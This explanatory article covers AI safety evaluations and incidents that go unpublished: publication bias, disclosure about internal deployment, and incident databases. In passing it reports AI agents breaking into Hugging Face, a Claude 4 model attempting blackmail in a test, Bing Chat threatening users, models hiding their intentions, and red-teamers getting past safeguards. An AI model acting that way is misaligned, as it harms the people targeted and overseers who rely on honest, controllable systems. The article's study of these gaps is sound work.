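# Unpublished AI safety evaluations and incidents: how researchers learn what the public record omits

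## What is the public record in AI safety, and how can something be missing from it?

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a conference in Arlington, Virginia, and found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards. The exercise was part of a testing programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST never released the report on the exercise, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays reporting by WIRED.

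AI safety is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. Its public record is everything about a system's tests and failures that an outsider can read without special access. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that before 2020 the code, models and methods behind most leading systems were broadly available, and that developers have since become more selective about what they share. The three researchers worry that a government which demands published evidence before it acts will neglect whatever companies keep to themselves.

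### The terms

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something harmful. In one common kind, red teaming, people play the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a systematic search, by dedicated individuals or teams, for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. In practice, the term is used more loosely. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a broad range of activities called red teaming, some so automated that they are hard to distinguish from ordinary benchmarking. So a company's statement that it "red-teamed" a model could mean that a few contractors spent an afternoon writing prompts or that a program sent the model a million of them.

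An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its operator authorised. A near miss is an incident that stopped short of harm. This distinction can determine whether anyone has to report the event. While amending the bill that became SB 53, California's 2025 law on large AI developers, lawmakers narrowed certain categories of "critical safety incident" to events that result in harm, so near misses in those categories no longer count, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Usage is also unsettled elsewhere. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop asked for consistent terms and common reporting formats.

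A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards, usually published at release. Redaction means removing material from a document before others can read it. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, often before release.

### What outsiders can read

Besides system cards, the public record contains research papers, government reports, press reports, company post-mortems and incident databases, which outside groups compile largely from news coverage. Someone chose what to include in each of these. A system card, for example, gives readers a summary of what the developer's staff and hired specialists found when they probed the model before release, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes.

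A developer can publish a long post-mortem and still control which parts of an incident outsiders examine. In August 2026 OpenAI published a 37-page technical account of how its agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the same day two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many of the key events happened that week, so there was some reason for the limit, but readers have to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of what happened before and after it.

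### Where a result can drop out

Some results are missing from the public record because nobody ran the test. To know whether a model makes a dangerous task easier, a tester needs a baseline for how far a motivated person would get with an ordinary web search. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* finds that red-team reports rarely include one, which leaves the model's added contribution unmeasured. A company could also run the baseline and leave it out of the report, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. Lack of time also prevents some tests from being run. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators get anything from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Two of them, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5,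 which is too short for an evaluation that takes three weeks to design and debug.

Results that people obtained and never wrote up are the hardest to illustrate, because they leave no document behind. The nearest public example is an incident involving Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web that Microsoft announced in February 2023. Users found that it sometimes turned hostile and threatened them. Microsoft patched the problems, but Casper and colleagues write that it never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind the behaviour. It is unknown whether an engineer wrote one for internal use. If so, Bing Chat is instead an example of a finished report that was withheld. The Arlington exercise is certainly an example of this, because a participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the testers wrote their report and that it never came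 out.

Partial release is more common than it looks, because a partly released result resembles a published one. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, reported on covert tests of whether four widely used AI platforms would help somebody plan an attack. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) names the four as Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini but labels them Platforms A to D in the results, so readers can see that every platform produced usable information but not which one produced what.

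The organisers' own paper on the Arlington exercise, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), leaves out different information. It describes the design, in which four model owners submitted systems and testers tried to make them misbehave in six categories of risk. But it refers to the sponsor only as an "undisclosed U.S. government partner", and it reports none of the "scientifically significant results" that it says the conference presentation would cover.

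Other results are published late. The Arlington testers had qualified through an earlier online round, part of a NIST pilot in September and October 2024. The report on that pilot, NIST (2025), is dated November 2025, about a year after the testing. OpenAI's delays are harder to measure. In September 2026 it disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning model behaviour at once, all of which it had found during training or evaluation over the preceding months, according to NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). The company conceded that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). OpenAI itself says disclosure matters because it lets other developers look for the same problem in their systems, so late disclosure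 delays those checks.

OpenAI's new framework for such reports will probably shorten the wait, but the company says it will give priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. Repeated instances of a familiar failure meet none of those criteria, so outsiders will learn from these reports what kinds of failure occur but will have little idea how often. An analyst quoted by NPR welcomed the framework and added that the process "remains internal and voluntary".

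### Models at work inside the company

Developers usually disclose information about a model when they release it, so the public record may not yet cover a model that is deployed only internally. A developer can use a model for months to write code or generate training data for the model's successor without having published a system card for it.

Writers disagree about which models count as internally deployed. The common definition counts only systems available exclusively to their developer. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead define an internally deployed model as one that carries out "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure, such as AI research, safety research, model evaluation and the upkeep of core systems. They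 prefer to call models that only the developer can use "unreleased models". Under the common definition, a developer could release a model and then stop reporting what that model was doing to the developer's training pipeline.

The paper asks developers for information of four kinds. Capabilities covers how internal models relate to public ones, how they score on benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models they take up. Usage covers the tasks they perform and how long they run without human steering. Under safety mitigations the developer would describe its monitoring and say whether it has tried to defeat that monitoring itself. Governance covers prohibited uses, staff access, internal review and the handling of incidents. Since the whole list is long, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues pick out four questions to answer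 first:

- What concerning behaviour does the developer watch for, and what will it do on seeing some?
- How do the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public models?
- What safety mitigations are in place?
- What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and by what method?

They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. The public would get a high-level version, redacted where even a summary would reveal too much, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details in private.

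Laws so far mainly provide for confidential reporting rather than publication. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. According to the legislature's analysis, amendments removed those assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. New York's RAISE Act also provides for confidential quarterly summaries.

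The paper acknowledges that developers have reasons to resist going further. Details of safeguards can help an attacker, and news that one company has shifted computing power to internal research could push its rivals to do the same. The objection most relevant to the public record, which the paper takes from METR, is that a company that must publish what it finds may stop looking hard. Disclosure rules would then lead to fewer tests, which is worse than unpublished findings because those can still come out later. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues answer that outside reviewers can agree to keep their reviews confidential. That may well keep developers looking, but it doesn't help readers who have no access to the reviews.

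The paper also acknowledges that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but it argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since published claims form a written record that others can hold against them later. This seems optimistic, because a written record deters a company only if contrary evidence is likely to surface, and outsiders have the least evidence about internal deployment. Inspection is the better remedy, and some has begun. The paper notes that METR examined the strongest internal models of four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) for a risk report it released in 2026.

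### Who holds the missing material, and how researchers reach it

The developer holds most of the information about an incident, including the logs. Logs matter more here than in many other fields because an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions, so investigators may fail to reproduce an incident, as participants in the NIST workshop discussed. If the company did not keep the log or will not share it, investigators may have no other way to observe what happened.

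Outside evaluators hold their own results and whatever the developer showed them, often under a non-disclosure agreement. Government institutes are in a similar position. Anthropic and OpenAI have let testers from the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine non-public versions of their safeguards. The institutes publish some of what they learn. For example, CAISI published findings from a large competition in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

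Regulators hold incident reports. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if somebody's life is in imminent danger. State officials may pass the report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it is exempt from the state's public records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains. Each report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the statute's text at Counsel Stack. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report that anonymises and aggregates these incidents, so the individual cases stay with officials. Courts hold material that the parties to a lawsuit have had to hand over, some of it under seal.

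Researchers can learn about this material by interviewing the people who ran the tests. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report, drew on 26 interviews and on observation at three public red-teaming events. Insiders sometimes come forward unasked, as WIRED's sources on the Arlington report apparently did in part. Archives, information requests and court orders can produce documents that nobody volunteered. Some evaluators accept confidential access and publish what the terms allow.

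The easiest method is to look for mentions that are already public, such as in a conference programme, an acknowledgement or a blog post. The Arlington participant had described the event in an earlier post, *Red Teaming 2*, which gave the venue, the number of systems under attack and the government bodies whose staff were there. The post gives a figure of over 500 participants for the first round, whereas Kennedy and colleagues count 457 enrolled. It is therefore good evidence that the exercise took place, but weaker evidence for the numbers.

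### Not tested, not found, not published

Suppose a system card says nothing about whether a model will deceive its users when that helps it finish a task. Perhaps nobody tested for deception, perhaps testers looked and found none, or perhaps they found some and the company did not publish the result. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

An outsider can check only whether a test's results were published, and a search may miss a blog post or a paper with an unexpected title. To establish that nobody ran the test, a researcher needs the full testing plan or someone who knew it. One evaluator's account is not enough, because another team may have run the test without telling that evaluator.

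A report that testers found nothing is informative only if it also states their method, how much access they had and how long they spent. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues describe evaluators who had only days to test a model, and who could send it questions and read its answers but could not examine its internal workings. Evaluators working under those conditions could plausibly miss a dangerous capability, which would make their result a false negative.

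The lack of a published evaluation is not reliable evidence of bad news either, because a developer may have tested a model thoroughly, got a dull, reassuring result, and not thought it worth writing up.

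## How does publication bias distort what the AI safety literature shows?

Publication bias occurs when a result's content affects its chance of publication. It can hide both reassuring and alarming results. These omissions distort the literature in opposite directions, so it helps to estimate the size of each.

### How selection changes the published share

Suppose developers run 20 safety evaluations and 6 of them (30%) find something worrying. If a worrying result has a 40% chance of publication and a reassuring result has a 90% chance, developers will publish, on average, 2.4 of the 6 worrying results and 12.6 of the 14 reassuring ones. Even if all 15 published results are accurate, only 16% of them will be worrying, about half the true share.

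Now suppose that, for the same 20 evaluations, worrying results have a 90% chance of being published and reassuring ones have a 30% chance. Readers will see, on average, 5.4 worrying results and 4.2 reassuring ones, so about 56% of what they read is worrying.

Developers are probably more willing to publish reassuring results than alarming ones, because they have commercial and legal reasons to be wary of bad news. Academic venues may favour alarming results. A researcher who gets past a model's safeguards can write a paper about it, while one who tries for a month and fails may have nothing to submit. But a paper that proposes a new defence is easier to publish if the defence works, and that is a reassuring result. Academic venues probably favour striking results of either kind, so someone who reads mostly about attacks will come away more pessimistic than someone who reads mostly about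 defences.

The odds of a worrying result among published evaluations equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two publication rates. In the first case the true odds are 6 to 14, or 0.43, and the ratio is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. Multiplying them gives odds of 0.19, which is a share of 16%. More testing doesn't remove the bias, because 2,000 evaluations with the same publication rates would also show 16%. A reader who knows the ratio can work backwards from 16% to the true share of 30%. Without the ratio, a published share of 16% is compatible with a true share of 16%, if there is no selection, and with a true share of 66%, if worrying results are ten times less likely to be published.

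### What silence implies

People also draw conclusions from results that never appear. Take the first set of publication rates again, and suppose outsiders know that a developer ran a test but have seen no result. Out of 100 such tests, 30 are worrying, and 18 of those stay unpublished. The other 70 are reassuring, and 7 of those stay unpublished. So 18 of the 25 unpublished results are worrying, and the lack of a published result raises the probability that the test result was worrying from 30% to 72%.

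Suppose instead that outsiders think the developer had only a 50% chance of running the test. Out of 100 cases, 50 now have no test, 9 have an unpublished worrying result and 3.5 have an unpublished reassuring one. A worrying result exists in 9 of these 62.5 silent cases, or 14%. Outsiders would have put the chance of a worrying result at 15% before the silence, so they have learned almost nothing from it. Silence makes a worrying result more likely if the test was run, but it also makes the test less likely to have been run, and here the two effects nearly cancel.

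In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that silence reveals bad news. It assumes that sellers know the quality of their products, can prove it at no cost, and may stay silent but can't lie. If buyers assume that silent sellers have products of average quality, every seller with an above-average product will speak up. That lowers the average among the remaining silent sellers, so the better ones speak up too, and this continues until only the sellers with the worst products stay silent. By the same reasoning, any developer with a reassuring result would publish it, and the public could assume that every unpublished result is worrying.

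This argument depends on buyers knowing that the seller has the information. Outsiders usually can't tell whether an AI developer has run a test, so a developer with a bad result can pass for one that never ran the test. Even slight doubt weakens the inference. If outsiders are 90% sure that the developer ran the test, silence implies a 50% chance that a worrying result exists, compared with 72% if they are certain.

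What a missing result implies therefore depends heavily on what outsiders know about the testing plan. If a developer reported a test for its last model but omits it from the next system card, there is a good chance that it ran the test again, and the omission is worth asking about. If no developer has ever mentioned the test, its absence means much less. The implication also depends on who is silent. Under the second set of publication rates, where reassuring results are the ones that tend to go unpublished, a test that outsiders know about but whose results never appear has only a 6% chance of having found something worrying.

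### How other fields measured the bias

To measure publication bias directly, researchers need a list of every study, published or not. Medicine has such a list for new drugs because companies seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must report the results of all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to the agency. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner's group used FDA reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They searched for a journal article matching each trial and compared what the article reported with what the FDA had concluded.

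The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that the researchers judged to convey a positive outcome, and 3 were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, when the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs also looked more effective in the journals, where the average effect was 32% larger than in the FDA's data. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%.

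These counts separate the effect of unpublished trials from the effect of favorable reporting. If the 22 missing trials had been the only problem, 37 of the 51 published trials would have looked positive, or 73%. The remaining rise to 94% comes from the 11 trials whose articles made the result look better than it was. A search for missing studies would therefore have found only about half of the distortion in this literature.

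Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones. That is 47% of the negative trials, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the same measure. Journals and Congress had by then introduced rules on registering trials and reporting their results, though with only four drugs it is hard to say how much the rules contributed to the improvement. For one of the four, vilazodone, journals published both positive trials and none of the five negative ones.

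In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits tested whether publication bias also occurs among academics, who have less money at stake in positive results than drug companies do. They studied experiments funded by a US programme that pays for surveys of representative samples of Americans. The programme reviews each proposal before funding it and requires a sample large enough to detect an effect, so a null result (one that doesn't support the hypothesis) can't easily be blamed on a poor study. They traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012 by searching for papers and, when they found none, writing to the researchers.

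About 60% of the experiments with strong results reached print, compared with 20% of those with null results. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, so most of the loss happened before any editor was involved. Among the experiments that researchers wrote up, the strength of the result made no significant difference to publication. Franco and colleagues also read 26 detailed replies from researchers who had abandoned a null result. Fifteen thought it had no chance of publication, and nine had moved on to other work. The remaining two had later published papers supporting their original hypothesis, using smaller and less representative samples. A follow-up on later projects from the same programme, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, found that researchers still tend to leave null results unwritten, though substantially less than before.

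Both of these designs work only where somebody has kept a complete list. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, covered a whole discipline without one. They used a language model, which they first checked against expert-coded answers, to extract information from 101,475 political science articles in 156 journals. Of the roughly 40,000 articles that used statistics, 94% reported a significant result in the abstract, and fewer than 2% reported only null results there.

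Without a list, Briggs and colleagues had to estimate how many null results there should have been. They assumed that three quarters of the hypotheses are true, that a test detects a true effect 25% of the time, and that it wrongly detects a false one 5% of the time. Under these assumptions, 80% of tests are null, so if each study runs five independent tests, about a third of studies should find nothing. From the gap between that third and the 2% among published studies, they conclude that a significant result is between ten and a hundred times more likely to be published than a null one.

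This evidence is weaker than Turner's or Franco's because the result depends on the assumptions. Briggs and colleagues varied them and still found strong selection under every combination they thought reasonable, so we can be fairly confident that the bias exists, but not of its size. They also looked only at abstracts, so some of the null results they count as missing may be reported in the body of a published article.

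### What is known about AI safety

Nobody keeps a complete register of AI evaluations, so the size of publication bias in AI safety has not been measured. The method of Briggs and colleagues does not solve this problem, because it needs an estimate of how often a test should give each result. Political scientists can get that estimate from statistical theory, but no theory predicts what share of safety evaluations should produce worrying results. Franco's method looks more promising, since it requires only a closed list from a single programme. A funder that pays for many evaluations could trace what became of each one, but this would not cover the tests that developers run with their own staff.

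Researchers do have evidence of gaps in what developers report. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) looked at whether developers report tests from before safeguards, after safeguards, or both. A test before safeguards uses a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, to estimate how much harm somebody could do after getting past the protections. A test after safeguards shows how well the protections work. The table gives Bowen and colleagues' findings.

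| Developer and model | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Reported in detail | Reported in detail |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Reported as thresholds crossed or not crossed, for a "low-refusal" version | Not reported |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Not reported | Reported, without specific refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks) | One sentence, which doesn't state the version | Same sentence |
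| Alibaba, Qwen | Not reported | A cursory evaluation |
| DeepSeek, V3 | Not reported | Not reported |

Outside evaluators did little to fill the gaps. Bowen and colleagues note that METR and the UK AI Security Institute mostly tested models with safeguards in place, possibly because they had no access to versions without them.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) summarises a small experiment in which researchers gave four models a set of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70% to 75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then turned the questions into requests that an attacker might make. GPT-4o complied with half of these, and the other three models complied with fewer than 15%. So o1 was close to GPT-4o in knowledge but to Claude and Gemini in how rarely it complied. A reader who saw only one of these results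 would not learn that o1 has the knowledge and depends on refusals for its safety, so that anyone who defeats the refusals gets the knowledge.

The researchers had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used the knowledge questions as a stand-in. They also describe the thresholds they used to sort the models as arbitrary. The experiment is best taken as an illustration. The survey of developers covers practice up to early 2025, and the companies have since released several generations of models.

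A more basic problem is that the survey can't prove a company left out a test because of what the test found, since outsiders don't know the unpublished result. A company that always tests after adding safeguards and always publishes the result doesn't show publication bias in the strict sense, because it isn't choosing what to publish based on the findings. Its readers still get a rosier picture than the full set of tests would give them.

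Casper and colleagues use the term "selective disclosure" for Microsoft's failure to publish a report on Bing Chat. They argue that publishing one wasn't in the company's public relations interest, which is plausible, but this is again a single case and can't show how common the practice is. Their paper is more useful on the selection that happens before anyone runs a test. Researchers study what they can measure easily. For example, catching a model making openly hostile remarks about a group of people is fairly simple, but detecting subtler prejudice in the associations it draws is much harder, and that prejudice can survive training against the open kind. Casper and colleagues also describe industry's large role in AI research, noting that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2023.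 That role gives companies influence over which questions get attention, though it doesn't show that they suppressed any results.

A developer can also test several versions of a model and report only the best result. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite research that found companies had tested several versions of a model to do well on particular benchmarks of general ability. They warn that something similar could happen with safety tests, though they don't claim that it has. If each of five versions independently had a 30% chance of a worrying result, a developer that reported only the best one would have a reassuring result to report more than 99% of the time.

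### Remedies, and who gains from them

Pre-registration is the most direct remedy for unreported results. Before running a study, researchers record their hypotheses, methods and analyses where others can check them, so outsiders know about the planned test. If the developer in the earlier example had pre-registered its test and outsiders could be sure that it went ahead, the chance of bad news when no result appeared would be 72% instead of 14%. Grossman and Milgrom's argument would also begin to apply, since a developer with a reassuring result would have a good reason to publish it and avoid suspicion.

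The evidence on pre-registration from other fields is encouraging but modest. Briggs and colleagues found that 6.3% of pre-registered articles had an abstract with only null results, compared with 1.7% of all statistical articles. They caution that researchers who choose to pre-register may differ from those who don't, so requiring pre-registration might not have the same effect. In a stricter version, the registered report, the journal accepts a study before the results are in. Briggs and colleagues cite an early comparison in psychology in which 96% of ordinary articles had significant results, compared with 44% of registered reports.

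STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, tries to improve the reports themselves. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society, and it applies for now to benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It is a checklist with six parts: the threat that the test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how humans or some other baseline performed, and how the developer interpreted the results. Several items bear directly on selective reporting:

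- Does the report state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability?
- Which version of the model did the testers use, and which safeguards were active?
- What evidence would have shown the developer's conclusion to be false, and did the developer pre-register it?
- Were there notable disagreements about what the results meant?

The second of these would have clarified Meta's sentence about Llama 3.1. When a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report.

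As McCaslin and colleagues make clear, STREAM is a standard for reporting, so a badly designed test can satisfy it. It also does little about tests that a developer never reports. In the antidepressant trials, a similar standard would have helped with the 11 that journals presented as positive, but much less with the 22 that were never published. Pre-registration has roughly the opposite strengths, so there is a good case for using both.

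The third remedy is to give researchers a place to publish null results. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, proposes a venue that accepts negative results and a register of planned experiments whose results the venue would promise to publish. The post also raises several problems with the idea. A failed experiment is not very informative unless competent people ran it, so someone would have to review the submissions, and the best reviewers may have more important work. Some safety work would stay private and never enter the register. If researchers left out dangerous topics, the gaps might point newcomers to them. The post concludes that the full scheme is probably not worth doing and suggests small grants for writing up negative results as a cheaper option.

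Franco's findings support the grants, since the typical null result in that study was never written up. But the objection about private work is the serious one, because a grant that may persuade an academic to finish a paper is unlikely to persuade a company to release an internal evaluation.

All of these remedies take time, and experts may not need them. *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists* (Heesen and Bright, 2025) considers a scientist who wants to learn the size of an effect and knows that a study appears only if its result is far enough from zero to count as significant. A naive reader would treat the published results as a fair sample, and their estimate would settle on an effect that is too large, no matter how many studies appeared. The informed scientist instead asks how likely each result is given that it was large enough to appear. This gives more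 weight to small effects, and with enough studies the scientist's estimate converges on the truth. Heesen and Bright also prove that such a scientist may sometimes prefer a biased literature. If it only matters whether the effect is positive or negative, one extreme result can settle the question, and reading the unremarkable studies as well wastes time.

Heesen and Bright don't conclude that publication bias is harmless. Society gets most of the benefit of science through what they call go-betweens, such as journalists, civil servants and consultants, who read scientific results from outside the field and are unlikely to know which studies go missing. When Heesen and Bright simulated a more ordinary problem, in which the reader has to estimate the size of an effect, publishing everything was generally better if reading took a realistic amount of effort, and naive readers gained more from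 it than informed ones. They think it can be fair to impose the burden of pre-registration on scientists for the sake of go-betweens, but they don't endorse any particular policy.

The argument is stronger in AI safety than in the fields it was made for. In the argument, an informed scientist knows the rule that decides what gets published, or can learn it from the pattern of published results. Learning it that way takes many comparable studies, but AI developers use different tests on different models and report the results in different ways. They also don't announce their rules for publication. An outside expert on AI evaluations is therefore in much the same position as a go-between, and no well-informed group of outsiders can correct for the bias and tell everyone else.

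*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that AI systems which search the literature, propose hypotheses and draft papers will inherit the literature's shortage of null results and make it worse. The paper estimates that a system with three stages more than doubles the distortion. That figure is the product of three multipliers (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2) that Chauhan chose as rough estimates and that nobody has measured in a working system. The underlying point doesn't depend on the figure, since a program can't retrieve a result that nobody recorded.

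### Incident databases

Incident databases draw their entries largely from the news, so reporters and editors decide much of what gets recorded. Suppose 100 incidents occur, 20 that cause visible harm and 80 near misses. If half of the harmful incidents and one in twenty of the near misses reach the news, a database will contain 10 harmful incidents and 4 near misses. Harmful incidents will then make up 71% of the entries but only 20% of the incidents that occurred. If journalists become twice as likely to report on AI failures, the number of entries will double even if the systems haven't changed.

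Researchers can estimate how many incidents are missing from two databases by counting how many appear in both. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. Suppose one database has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 12 appear in both. The first database contains 12 of the second one's 40 incidents, or 30%. If the second database is a fair sample of all incidents, the first contains about 30% of all incidents, which implies a total of about 60/0.3, or 200. Together the databases hold 88 different incidents, so about 112 are missing from both.

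The estimate assumes that an incident's presence on one list doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. That is false if both lists draw on the same press coverage. A widely reported incident will probably be on both, and an incident that no journalist heard about will be on neither. This makes the overlap larger than it would be for independent lists, which lowers the estimated total. If the compilers use only news reports, 200 is an estimate of how many incidents the press covered. If the press covered half of all incidents, the true total would be 400, and readers couldn't tell this from the two lists.

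If the compilers specialise in different kinds of incident, or describe the same incident so differently that nobody notices the match, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. But for lists that rely on the same newspapers, 200 is probably too low.

A better check would compare a news-based list with one that doesn't depend on the press, such as the incident reports that California collects from developers. But counting the overlap requires matching individual cases, which outsiders couldn't do because officials don't release them.

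## Why do companies and governments leave evaluations and incidents unpublished?

Many results probably stay unpublished because writing them up takes time and the people who could do it have other work. Most of the null results that Franco and colleagues traced went unpublished this way, and an AI incident can take far more effort to write up than a survey. OpenAI's post-mortem of the break-in at Hugging Face and the outside analysis total 128 pages. Both came out on 26 August 2026, more than six weeks after the week that the outside reviewers examined. Fortune notes that OpenAI had already described part of the incident at a security conference on 5 August. No company will put that much work into reporting every odd thing a model does in training.

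Government testers also have few people to write up results. CAISI, the US testing centre, received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector. An office with too few staff can leave results unwritten without anyone deciding to hide them, but lack of time doesn't explain why a finished paper or report is never published.

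### Competition and reputation

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which excerpts the report, quotes a current researcher who couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT.

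The scientists also said DeepMind was concerned about appearances. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back work that showed Google's own models performing poorly, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The second decision is surprising, because publishing that work would have made Google look better by comparison. Perhaps managers feared that OpenAI would respond by publishing work on weaknesses in Google's models. DeepMind told the Financial Times that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. This is compatible with the scientists' account, because an embargo only delays a paper.

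The report is good evidence that DeepMind's rules slow publication. It is weaker evidence about safety evaluations, because the embargo applies to research with strategic value, and it is unclear how many of the delayed papers dealt with safety.

A company that restricts publication may also lose staff. By August 2026 DeepMind was hiring about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly 12, according to figures from the research firm Zeki in Fortune (2026). A quarter of those who had left in the past year went to Anthropic. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits others, such as better pay elsewhere. If Zeki is right, competition for staff gives companies a reason to publish, even though competition for customers discourages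 it.

Companies that publish bad news can also suffer for it. In May 2025 Anthropic reported, in the system card for its Claude 4 models, that one of them had attempted blackmail in a contrived test. Much of the press coverage treated this as a fault specific to Claude. The next month Anthropic published similar tests of other developers' models, and many of those models behaved the same way. A company can avoid such coverage by not running these tests or not publishing the results.

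### Do companies keep safety findings to themselves?

A company might also withhold a safety finding because it is commercially valuable. A method that stops an AI agent from deleting a customer's files is a selling point, and publishing it gives it to competitors. Self-driving car companies seem to keep crash data private for a similar reason. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) found that these companies treat safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. The comparison isn't perfect, because a self-driving car company usually has to satisfy regulators that its cars are safe before it can sell rides, whereas an AI developer can often release a model without doing so.

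Companies should have less incentive to keep safety methods secret when those methods reduce the gravest risks. A customer who buys a more reliable model gets most of the benefit, but a lower chance of catastrophe benefits everyone, whichever company they buy from. Few customers will pay extra for that, so a company gains little by keeping the method secret.

A finding may go unpublished for innocent reasons. It may be a small improvement on something already public, it may be dangerous to share, or the researchers may have moved to another project. Some safety research also makes models more capable, such as techniques for supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check, and a company could reasonably hesitate to publish it. Companies have also published safety work that helps their rivals. Anthropic described how it trains models to follow a written set of principles, and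 OpenAI warned that models can learn to hide their intentions when developers penalise them for revealing bad ones.

Companies plausibly withhold some safety findings, but the public evidence doesn't show how often. Only someone who saw the approval process can tell whether a product team blocked an unpublished paper or its author abandoned it.

### Lawsuits and attackers

If a model harms someone and they sue, an internal evaluation showing that the developer knew of the danger would help their case. Publishing the evaluation also lets potential plaintiffs know it exists. California's SB 53 gives lawyers another reason for caution. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so leaving a statement out is often safer than making it. Legal risk is a plausible reason for not publishing, but it is hard to document because companies keep their lawyers' advice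 confidential.

There is better evidence that companies and governments withhold details that would help an attacker. Testers from the US and UK institutes examined OpenAI's products, and OpenAI said on its blog that the work with NIST had produced insights about two novel vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. Security researchers normally report a flaw to the company privately and publish after giving it time to fix the problem. That practice justifies delaying publication but not withholding the details permanently. However, some attacks on language models have no complete fix, and researchers may need to keep those methods private for much longer.

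### The report from Arlington

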